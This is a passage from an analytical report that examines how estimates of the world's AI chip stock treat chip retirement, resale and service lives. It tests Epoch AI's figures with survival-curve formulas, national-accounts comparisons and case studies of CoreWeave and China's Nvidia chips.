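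### Do the published figures follow the curve?

Epoch AI published the capacity of each GPU generation for every quarter, so anyone can check the retirement step against the results. The capacity of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell 8 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, from 8.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second (about 890,000 H100-equivalents) to 8.2 × 10²⁰ (about 820,000).

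The survival curve explains less than half of this change. Applied to the quarterly additions in the same data, it would have removed only about 30,000 H100-equivalents in those six months. The curve fits the older generations, Volta (the V100) and Pascal (the P100), even less well.

| Generation | Period | Published capacity at start | Published capacity at end | End capacity implied by the curve |
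|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Q2 to Q4 2024 | 890 | 820 | About 860 |
| Volta | Q3 2023 to Q4 2024 | 81 | 81 | About 53 |
| Pascal | Q3 2018 to Q4 2024 | 2.2 | 2.2 | About 0.2 |

*Thousands of H100-equivalents, at 16-bit speed.*

By the end of 2024, the Pascal GPUs were between 6 and 7.5 years old. Under the curve, about a tenth of them should have remained, but the published figure for their capacity had not changed since 2018.

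The declines may come mostly from clusters that Epoch AI recorded as replaced. Removing whole clusters would produce sudden drops with flat stretches between them, as in the Volta series, where capacity fell by about 25% over the first three quarters of 2023 and then stayed the same until the series ended.

The discrepancy barely affects the total, because Volta and Pascal together made up only 2 percent of it at the end of 2024. It does matter when the Ampere decline is cited as evidence of how fast A100s leave service, because the decline at best reflects an assumed curve and may reflect upgrades at a few data centers, scaled up fivefold.

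### The one-twelfth bound on second-hand chips

Epoch AI bounds double-counted resales at one-twelfth by assuming that GPUs stay in a data center for three years before their owners sell them and that computing power grows 2.3-fold a year.

The bound is generous in one respect, since it allows for the resale of every GPU at age three and the appearance of every buyer's cluster in the data. Most owners keep their chips longer or never sell them. But it depends heavily on both inputs:

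| Annual growth in computing power | Sold after 2 years | Sold after 3 years | Sold after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 1.5-fold | 44% | 30% | 20% |

If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, a bound of one-twelfth would rise to almost one-third. The bound applies only to computing power, and resale could inflate a count of GPUs by more.

In this estimate, resale should distort the mix of chips more than the total. Epoch AI scales each quarter's known clusters to match Nvidia's revenue, which resales do not raise. If a startup's used A100s appear as a new cluster in 2024, the method assigns them some of the money that customers spent on H100s. The A100 then seems to have sold for longer than it did. Epoch AI acknowledges that older generations may linger in its data for this reason.

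### The 2026 sales dataset subtracts nothing

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips in its dataset of AI chip sales. It argues that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running, and that retirements can have only a small effect while deployments are growing quickly. Its description of the method gives three to six years as the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI acknowledges that owners may already have retired some chips from 2022, and says it left this out for simplicity.

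The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Earlier sales are harder to estimate, but Epoch AI argues that they matter little, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, for example, 84 percent of all the capacity ever sold is less than two years old.

Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips starts in January 2022, so it includes in full every chip sold since then and leaves out all earlier ones. At the end of 2025, this was equivalent to assuming that all Nvidia chips retire at exactly four years old. The implied life rises to five years at the end of 2026 and will keep growing by a year every year unless Epoch AI moves the starting date or begins to subtract retirements. The implied life is a year shorter for Google's TPUs and two years shorter for Amazon's,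 AMD's and Huawei's chips.

The late start lowers the total relative to the installed stock, and not subtracting retired chips raises it. The error from the late start is small for Nvidia. According to the 2025 estimate, its GPUs provided about 330,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2021. Even if all of them were still running, adding them would raise the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by less than 2 percent. The dataset also omits the seven- and eight-year-old TPUs that Google says are fully used, and there is no similar estimate of their capacity.

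A sales dataset needs to be adjusted for retirement only when someone presents its total as hardware that exists now. Epoch AI did this when it launched its dataset, calling the data a picture of the "global stock of AI compute".

### Counting chips by owner

Epoch AI estimates which companies own the chips by dividing the sales totals among the buyers, with no general deduction for retirement or resale. If Microsoft bought an A100 in 2022, the chip still counts toward Microsoft's total, even if Microsoft has since scrapped or sold it.

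Two of Epoch AI's estimates are partial exceptions for chips that change hands or leave a site. Epoch separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, and assumes that none of these came from chips Nvidia had attributed to its largest customers. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, Epoch relies mainly on the capacity operating at two large sites near Memphis. If xAI removed old chips from those sites, an updated estimate of their capacity could reflect the removal without a survival curve.

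Epoch AI makes an explicit retirement assumption only for CoreWeave. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022, and 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts a year later. Many of the early GPUs were weaker cards, and Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of them during 2023.

CoreWeave's figures offer some support for this. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If CoreWeave had kept all its old GPUs, the 60 megawatts it added would have powered about 40,800 H100s, for a total of 57,800 GPUs, nearly 5,000 more than it reported. If it had removed half the old GPUs, it would have had 65 megawatts for H100s, enough for about 44,200. With the 8,500 remaining old GPUs, the total would have been 52,700, within 1 percent of the reported count.

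The figures match exactly if CoreWeave removed 47 percent of its old GPUs. But the result is sensitive to the power estimate. At about 1,670 watts per new GPU, CoreWeave need not have retired any. It could also have sold the old GPUs, in which case they would still be in the world's stock. When a company publishes both its GPU count and its power capacity, outsiders can compare the two to look for retirements that neither figure alone would reveal.

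For 2026, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retires no GPUs, because demand for older generations remains strong. The assumption fits CoreWeave's contract renewals, though these don't show how many GPUs have failed.

### Counting chips by user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the computing capacity available to five leading AI developers. None of the estimates includes a general deduction for chip retirement. The effect of this omission depends on whether the estimate starts from power or from purchases.

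Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of each year. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay, and that they stay in use for several years because OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

If OpenAI had instead replaced all the chips it was using at the end of 2023 with Blackwell GPUs drawing the same 0.2 gigawatts, its total power would have been the same but its computing capacity would have been higher. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 340 H100-equivalents with A100s, 690 with H100s and 1,210 with Blackwell GPUs. The swap would have added between 100,000 and 175,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 to 10 percent of the estimate, depending on the mix of A100s and H100s replaced.

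Overlooking retirements therefore makes an estimate based on sales too high, because it still counts the old chips. It makes an estimate based on power too low, because the estimate assumes that part of the building still holds old chips that the operator has replaced with better ones. This second error also applies to Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity, which relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in an OpenAI memo to investors.

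For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts from the chips that each company owns and subtracts those not yet in operation. It assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use:

| Company, end of 2025 | Capacity owned | Capacity in operation | Reduction for installation delay | Reduction for retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 3.42 million | 31% | None |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.72 million | 26% | None |

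*Median estimates in H100-equivalents.*

Epoch AI then estimates what share of the operating chips goes to each company's leading AI developers. Allowing for installation time removes more than a quarter of each fleet from the count of operating chips, because so many of the chips are new. Leaving out retirement matters much less here than leaving out installation time would have, although Epoch AI has little direct evidence on how long installation takes. CoreWeave reported about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

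### Clusters and forecasts

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, also uses Epoch AI's cluster data. The researchers record cluster shutdowns and chip upgrades instead of applying an assumed lifespan, and they enter an upgraded cluster as a new record linked to the old one.

Actual closing dates are better evidence than an assumed curve, but they are harder to find than opening dates, so clusters with no known closing date will tend to stay in the data too long. A recorded closing also applies to the whole site, so it doesn't show how old each chip was or whether the owner moved the chips to another building.

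Forecasts need a rule for retirement as well, since they have to carry today's chips into future years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, lists yearly production alongside the "cumulative H100e available". Comparing the two shows how much goes missing between one year and the next:

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
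|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced during the year | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Available | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Previous stock plus production | | 9 | 19.5 | 43 | 100 |
| Difference | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

If the differences were retirements, owners would have retired 13 to 18 percent of the previous year's stock in each of three years and then nothing in the fifth year, which would be strange because the stock of old chips was largest then. Rounding, or a delay between production and use, probably explains at least part of the differences.

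Retirement affects forecasts of electricity use and electronic waste differently from estimates of the stock. At sites short of power, a forecast that subtracts the retired chips' electricity use without adding that of their replacements would underestimate demand. A waste forecast depends even more directly on the assumed lifetime, because it counts the retired chips themselves. If unit sales double every year and owners scrap every chip at the same age, lowering that age from five years to three quadruples the number of chips scrapped this year. A lifetime assumption that is accurate enough for estimating the stock can therefore be far too rough for estimating waste.

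The table lists each estimate's assumptions. "None" means that the estimator applies no lifetime, not that the estimator assumes chips last forever.

| Estimate | What it counts | Lifetime | Curve shape | Basis | Treatment of resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Nvidia computing power (2025) | Capacity of Nvidia data center GPUs in service | Mean of 5 years, standard deviation of 1.5 | Normal | Failures on Titan and in the Llama 3 run; AI Impacts for the spread | Some double counting, which Epoch AI puts below one-twelfth |
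| Epoch AI, chip sales (2026) | Chips sold or delivered since 2022, 2023 or 2024, depending on the designer | None | None | Rapid growth makes retirements a small share | Counts the first sale only |
| Epoch AI, chip owners (2026) | Mostly delivered chips, by owner | None, except that half of CoreWeave's 2022 fleet leaves in 2023 | One-time removal at CoreWeave | Judgment that many of CoreWeave's early cards had gone | Chips stay with the first buyer; separate estimate for smuggling |
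| Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips (2026) | Rented capacity, from disclosed power | None; chips stay for "multiple years" | None | Long rental contracts | No adjustment |
| Epoch AI, Google's and Meta's chips (2026) | Purchased capacity in operation | None | None | Adjusts only for installation delay | No adjustment |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, cluster dataset | Individual AI clusters | Ends at the closing or upgrade date, if known | None | Public information about each site | Resold chips may appear again in a new cluster |
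| AI 2027 | Forecast capacity available | Totals imply a loss of 0 to 18 percent a year, if the gaps are retirements | Totals do not determine one | Difference between production and stock | Totals do not show resale |

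## How retirement assumptions change totals and growth rates

The retained share is the installed stock divided by cumulative sales. If it is 95 percent, a sales total overstates the stock by about 5 percent. The retained share is higher when chips last longer. It is also higher when sales have been growing quickly, because most chips were then sold recently.

### The retained share under steady growth

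Suppose sales have long grown by a factor G every year, and every chip lasts exactly L years. The retired chips are then all the chips sold more than L years ago. Cumulative sales also grow by a factor of G a year, so L years ago they were G^(−L) times today's total. Subtracting them leaves

retained share = 1 − G^(−L)

If cumulative sales grow 2.5-fold a year and every chip retires after three years, the retired chips make up 1/2.5³, or 6.4 percent, of all chips sold to date. The other 93.6 percent are still in service.

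Now suppose chips leave at a constant hazard d, whatever their age. Let C be cumulative sales and K the installed stock. If C grows G-fold a year, chips sell at a yearly rate of C × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under steady growth the stock grows at the same pace, so its net gain, K × ln G, equals sales minus losses:

K × ln G = C × ln G − d × K

retained share = K / C = ln G / (ln G + d)

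At 2.5-fold growth, ln G is 0.916, so a hazard of 9 percent a year gives 0.916/1.006, or 91 percent.

Neither formula depends on the date, so the stock is a fixed fraction of cumulative sales and grows at the same rate as sales. Assuming the wrong lifetime makes every year's total wrong by the same percentage but doesn't change the estimated growth rate.

The table shows the retained share at several growth rates. The last column shows the fixed life chips would need for 95 percent of all chips sold to still be in service.

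| Yearly growth in sales | All last 2 years | All last 3 years | All last 5 years | Normal, mean 5, deviation 1.5 | Constant hazard, mean 5 | Life needed to retain 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 91% | 97% | 99.7% | 99% | 86% | 2.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 84% | 94% | 99.0% | 97% | 82% | 3.3 years |
| 2.3-fold | 81% | 92% | 98.4% | 97% | 81% | 3.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 56% | 70% | 87% | 84% | 67% | 7.4 years |
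| 1.3-fold | 41% | 54% | 73% | 71% | 57% | 11.4 years |

Epoch AI fitted a trend of 3.3-fold yearly growth to the computing capacity sold since 2022, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1, and called the effect of depreciation on its totals negligible. At that growth rate, retiring chips after only three years would remove less than 3 percent of all capacity ever sold. Since 2024, however, sales have grown only about 2.5-fold a year, which raises the loss to 6 percent. That is still small compared with the uncertainty in the sales estimates. If growth fell to 1.3-fold a year and stayed there, retiring chips after three years would eventually remove almost half of all capacity ever sold.

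### Why a spread of lifetimes lowers the share

Real chips don't all last equally long. If T is the life of an individual chip, both formulas are special cases of

retained share = 1 − average of G^(−T)

Suppose half of all chips last two years and the other half eight, for a mean of five. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 16 percent of the short-lived chips ever sold have retired, and less than 0.1 percent of the long-lived ones. Overall, 8 percent of chips have retired. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only 1 percent would have.

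Variation in chip lifetimes lowers the share still in service because chips that fail early come from recent cohorts, which are large. Chips that last longer than average don't offset these losses, because the cohorts old enough for the extra life to matter are far smaller.

The shape of the retirement curve can matter more than its mean. At 2.5-fold growth, shortening a fixed life from five years to three lowers the retained share from 99 to 94 percent. Keeping the five-year mean but switching to a constant hazard lowers it to 82 percent. That hazard would remove about 18 percent of new chips in their first year, far more than the replacement rates of under 1 percent on the Delta system in Illinois. Adding a random loss of 1 percent a year to the normal curve is closer to that evidence and gives a retained share of about 96 percent.

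Anyone estimating today's world stock should therefore focus mainly on losses in the first two or three years of service. Evidence about losses in year seven will matter later, or for owners whose chips are unusually old.

### Epoch AI's test of three- and nine-year lives

In its 2025 estimate of the computing power of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI repeated the calculation with mean lifetimes of three and nine years instead of its usual five, keeping the standard deviation at 1.5 years. The total was 3 × 10²¹ operations per second with the three-year mean and 4 × 10²¹ with the nine-year mean, and it grew 2.3-fold a year in both cases.

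Much of the one-third increase in Epoch AI's total when the mean life triples comes from rounding. Scaling the central estimate of 3.9 × 10²¹ by the retained shares that the formula gives for the three curves produces about 3.4 × 10²¹ for the three-year mean and 4.0 × 10²¹ for the nine-year mean. These values differ by less than 20 percent and round to Epoch AI's figures. The formula assumes steady growth, which Nvidia's sales did not have, so Epoch AI's unrounded results may differ somewhat.

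Other inputs had at least as much effect as the assumed mean life. When Epoch AI varied the delay between sale and first use from one month to six, the total ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹. Grouping the data by year instead of by quarter lowered the growth rate from 2.3-fold to 2.1-fold, whereas changing the mean life left it at 2.3-fold.

### The same result in national accounts

National accountants have long known that a wrong service life does more damage to the level of a capital stock than to its growth. The OECD manual proves this for a geometric profile with depreciation rate δ. If investment grows at a constant rate g and is I₀ in year 0, the stocks at the end of that year and the next are

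K₀ = I₀ × (1 + g) / (g + δ)

K₁ = I₀ × (1 + g)² / (g + δ)

Dividing the second by the first leaves 1 + g, so δ cancels out. Here g is the yearly growth rate as a percentage, so 2.5-fold growth means a g of 150 percent.

The manual includes a caveat from the economist Erwin Diewert that the result holds for one fairly uniform kind of asset but can fail for a mixture, because the assumed lives change how much each kind counts in the total. Suppose two chip designs have equal cumulative sales, but sales of one grow 2.5-fold a year and sales of the other grow 1.2-fold. With no retirement, their combined stock grows 1.85-fold over the next year. If all chips last three years, it grows 2.1-fold, because retirement removes more than half of the slow-growing design's chips and only 6 percent of the fast-growing one's.

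#### Tests in Canada and the Netherlands

Statistics Canada recalculated the country's manufacturing capital stock for 1950 to 1998 using different assumed service lives. According to the OECD, halving all service lives lowered the stock by up to 50 percent, and lengthening them by half raised it by up to 40 percent. Shortening or lengthening them by a tenth changed the stock by 7 or 8 percent.

Accelerator totals are much less sensitive to the assumed lifetime while sales are growing quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, cutting a fixed five-year life by a tenth lowers the stock by only 0.6 percent, and halving that life lowers the stock by 9 percent.

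Assuming shorter service lives generally raised the estimated growth rate of Canada's capital stock before 1971 and lowered it afterwards. In a similar test by Statistics Netherlands on machinery in the chemical industry, growth rates became steadier as the assumed lives became longer, because with long lives a single year's purchases or retirements are small compared with the whole stock.

#### Other countries' assumptions applied to the United States

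Pionnier, Zinni and Baret ran a larger test in *Measuring Capital and Multi-factor Productivity*, applying the depreciation rates of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to American investment data. Italian rates reduced the estimated US net capital stock only slightly, while other countries' rates reduced it by up to a third. The stock's average growth between 1998 and 2019 hardly changed.

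Pionnier and colleagues explain the contrast with a short equation:

growth of the stock = investment / previous stock − δ

A higher depreciation rate (δ) lowers growth directly. It also makes the previous stock smaller, so the same investment adds a larger percentage to it. Over two decades of ordinary investment, the two effects nearly cancelled out. After the 2008 financial crisis, investment was too weak for the second effect to offset the first, so higher depreciation rates lowered growth.

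Capital services, a measure that weights each asset by what it would cost to rent, followed the same pattern:

| Period | Yearly growth with US depreciation rates | Yearly growth with French rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2006 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 2006–2012 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 2012–2019 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 1998–2019 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Growth was faster in the boom and slower in the slump with the higher French rates. Assuming short lives for AI chips would have the same effect on estimates of their stock, since a stock that turns over quickly follows recent purchases more closely.

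The size of the American effect does not apply to chips because it came mostly from buildings. France, for example, depreciates dwellings five times as fast as the United States does. For computer hardware, the other countries' depreciation rates were between 0.8 and 1.4 times the American rate.

#### When service lives change

The growth result also holds only if newer cohorts last as long as older ones did. Most statistical offices assume fixed asset lives, but the OECD describes exceptions. The United Kingdom shortens the assumed lives of most long-lived assets by just over 1 percent each year, and Finland has made similar reductions for machinery.

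If faster chip releases shortened service lives from six years to four, the stock would grow more slowly than sales until the shift was complete. An estimator who applied a single lifetime to all cohorts would miss this slowdown. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the full shift would shrink the stock by about 2 percent relative to six-year lives, too little to detect in the published estimates. With 1.3-fold growth, the reduction would be 18 percent.

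### Why retirement matters more for units and power

How much retirement reduces an estimate depends on whether it counts chips or computing capacity, because the two grow at different rates. Capacity grows faster because each new generation does more work per chip. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, as they used both more chips and better ones.

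AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip production contributing 1.65-fold and more efficient chips 1.35-fold. If all chips lasted three years, retirement would remove 9 percent of cumulative capacity at 2.25-fold growth and 22 percent of cumulative chip production at 1.65-fold growth.

Nvidia's sales offer a direct comparison. Epoch AI has central estimates for each of its data center chips from early 2022 to late October 2025. The table adds them up by year of sale, with each year's share of the total in brackets:

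| Year of sale | Chips | Power at full load | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.77 million (8%) | 0.32 GW (4%) | 0.27 million (2%) |
| 2023 | 1.29 million (14%) | 0.82 GW (11%) | 1.10 million (10%) |
| 2024 | 3.84 million (40%) | 2.50 GW (34%) | 3.32 million (29%) |
| 2025, to October 26 | 3.58 million (38%) | 3.70 GW (50%) | 6.69 million (59%) |
| Total | 9.47 million | 7.33 GW | 11.38 million |

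The average Nvidia chip sold in 2022 drew up to 415 watts and provided 0.35 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The average chip sold in 2025 drew up to about 1,030 watts and provided 1.87 H100-equivalents. Power per chip rose 2.5-fold, while capacity per chip rose more than fivefold. Old chips therefore make up a smaller share of total power than of the chip count, but a larger share of total power than of computing capacity.

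Applying retirement assumptions to the same quarterly estimates gives the following reductions as of late October 2025:

| Assumption | Chips removed | Power removed | Capacity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lives, mean 5 years, deviation 1.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All chips retire at 3 years | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| All chips retire at 2 years | 18% | 12% | 9% |

These percentages would be somewhat higher if the data included chips from before 2022. Even the two-year limit that some critics of the industry have defended would remove only a small share of total capacity, though it would remove almost a fifth of units.

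Growth in units also slowed well before growth in capacity did. Nvidia's annualized sales in the first ten months of 2025 were only about 14 percent higher than in 2024 when measured in chips, but nearly 2.5 times as high when measured in capacity. Falling sales of the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, explain part of the difference. These figures exclude other designers' chips. Still, an estimator who counts Nvidia's chips by unit will need a good retirement curve years before one who counts H100-equivalents.

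### When sales slow down

The growth result depends on steady growth, and Epoch AI's figures for 2025 already differ slightly from that pattern. The stock grew threefold, while new installations grew 2.7-fold. Because a stock contains several years of purchases, its growth rate takes time to adjust when sales speed up or slow down. Until it adjusts, the assumed lifetime affects both the growth rate and the total.

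Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then level off, so that owners buy the same amount of capacity every year:

| Years after sales level off | Retained share, 3-year lives | Retained share, 5-year lives | Past year's growth in cumulative sales | Past year's growth in stock, 3-year lives | Past year's growth in stock, 5-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
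| 3 | 73% | 96% | 32% | 13% | 30% |
| 5 | 49% | 82% | 20% | 0% | 7% |
| 8 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

One year after the change, the three growth rates are still close. In the third year, the stock grows by 13 percent if we assume three-year lives and by 32 percent if we ignore retirement. In the eighth year, cumulative sales still grow by 12 percent, although the stock stopped growing years earlier.

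A dataset that doesn't subtract retired or failed chips therefore becomes misleading gradually, with no sudden jump for users to notice. Because the error appears only after years of good results, users may think the method needs no correction.

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since the surge of 2023, but sales are still far from flat. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

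### The retirement wave after a boom

A purchasing boom leads to a wave of retirements one service life later. At 2.5-fold growth, buyers add more than 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If all of those chips last five years, 30 million H100-equivalents will retire in 2031. What that does to the stock depends on sales in that year:

| Sales in 2031 (H100-equivalents) | Retirements | Change in the stock |
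|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion (2.5-fold growth continues) | 30 million | +2.9 billion |
| 30 million (same as 2026) | 30 million | None |
| 20 million | 30 million | −10 million |

In the first case, retirements equal about 1 percent of sales, so an estimate can leave them out. In the last case, the stock shrinks even though owners are still buying 20 million H100-equivalents a year. This decline doesn't appear in cumulative sales, because they never fall.

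If chip lifetimes varied, retirements would be spread over more years and have a lower peak. If lifetimes followed a normal curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5, about a quarter of the 2026 cohort would retire in the peak year, and about two thirds would retire between the ages of three and a half and six and a half. Retirements may be more concentrated than that, though, as they were when Microsoft closed cloud product lines and when Titan's circuit boards failed.

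A single company can face such a wave of retirements while the world's stock keeps growing. If a cloud company bought most of its H100s in 2023 and 2024 and has bought few chips since, its chips are all roughly the same age, so world growth rates are almost no help in estimating how many remain.

### When supply stops

An owner who can't buy new chips has no growth to hide the losses. The share of the remaining chips that survive another t years depends only on their present age, a, and the survival function:

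share surviving = S(a + t) / S(a)

For chips that are one year old when supply stops, the result varies greatly with the retirement assumption:

| Assumption | In service after 3 years | In service after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1% a year | 97% | 95% |
| Constant hazard of 9% a year | 76% | 64% |
| Normal lives, mean 5 years, deviation 1.5 | 75% | 25% |
| All chips retire at 5 years | 100% | 0% |

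The constant 9 percent hazard and the normal curve leave almost the same number of chips after three years, so an analyst could not distinguish them using observations up to that point. After five years, the constant hazard leaves more than twice as many chips as the normal curve, because losses on the normal curve speed up as the cohort passes age four.

The ranking also differs from the one in a growing stock. At 2.5-fold growth, the normal curve retains 97 percent of cumulative sales and the 9 percent hazard retains 91 percent, because most chips are new and the normal curve removes few chips early. An assumption that gives a higher world total can therefore give a lower total for a country that has lost its supply.

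None of these rates is a measured hazard rate for the H100. The 9 percent rate is based on interruptions in the Llama 3 training run, the 1 percent rate is close to Delta's replacement rates for fairly young chips, and the five-year mean is Epoch AI's assumption.

#### China's older Nvidia chips

China is a partial real-world example. After the US export restrictions of October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, modified versions of the A100 and H100, and later the H20. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the A800 and H800 ended in the last quarter of 2023, and that H20 sales began in early 2024 and had nearly stopped by the third quarter of 2025.

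| Chip | Period of sale | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to late 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Early to late 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Total | | 1,733,000 | 378,000 |

The next table applies three retirement assumptions to these chips, quarter by quarter. It treats each chip as entering service when Nvidia sold it and adds no sales after the third quarter of 2025:

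| Thousands of H100-equivalents in service | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retirement | 378 | 378 | 378 |
| Constant hazard of 1% a year | 368 | 361 | 354 |
| Constant hazard of 9% a year | 297 | 248 | 207 |
| Normal lives, mean 5 years, deviation 1.5 | 345 | 214 | 57 |

The highest and lowest estimates that include retirement differ by about a quarter at the end of 2026 and more than sixfold by the end of 2030. The same assumptions would change a world total by less than a tenth if that total were growing 2.5-fold a year.

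The normal curve probably removes Chinese owners' H800s and H20s too early. It is a reasonable guess for owners who can replace a five-year-old chip with a much better one. Chinese owners who can't get new Nvidia chips have more reason to repair old ones, so the right curve for them is closer to one that counts only permanent losses. Losses could still rise steeply if the H800 or H20 has a weakness that appears only with age, as Titan's boards did, and spare parts would be hard to get.

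These 378,000 H100-equivalents exclude A100s bought before the restrictions, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China also still gets new chips from Huawei. In the same Epoch AI estimates, Huawei's chips provided about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 528,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure alone exceeds Nvidia's total sales of the three models it made for China. As long as Huawei's output keeps growing, retirement will remove a much smaller share of China's total than of its older Nvidia chips.

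Retirement could still change China's share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that share at about 10 percent of the capacity sold since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. If China had kept 80 percent of its capacity in service and everyone else 97 percent, its share of the installed stock would be 8.4 percent. Compared with a 97 percent rate everywhere, this would reduce the world total by less than 2 percent.
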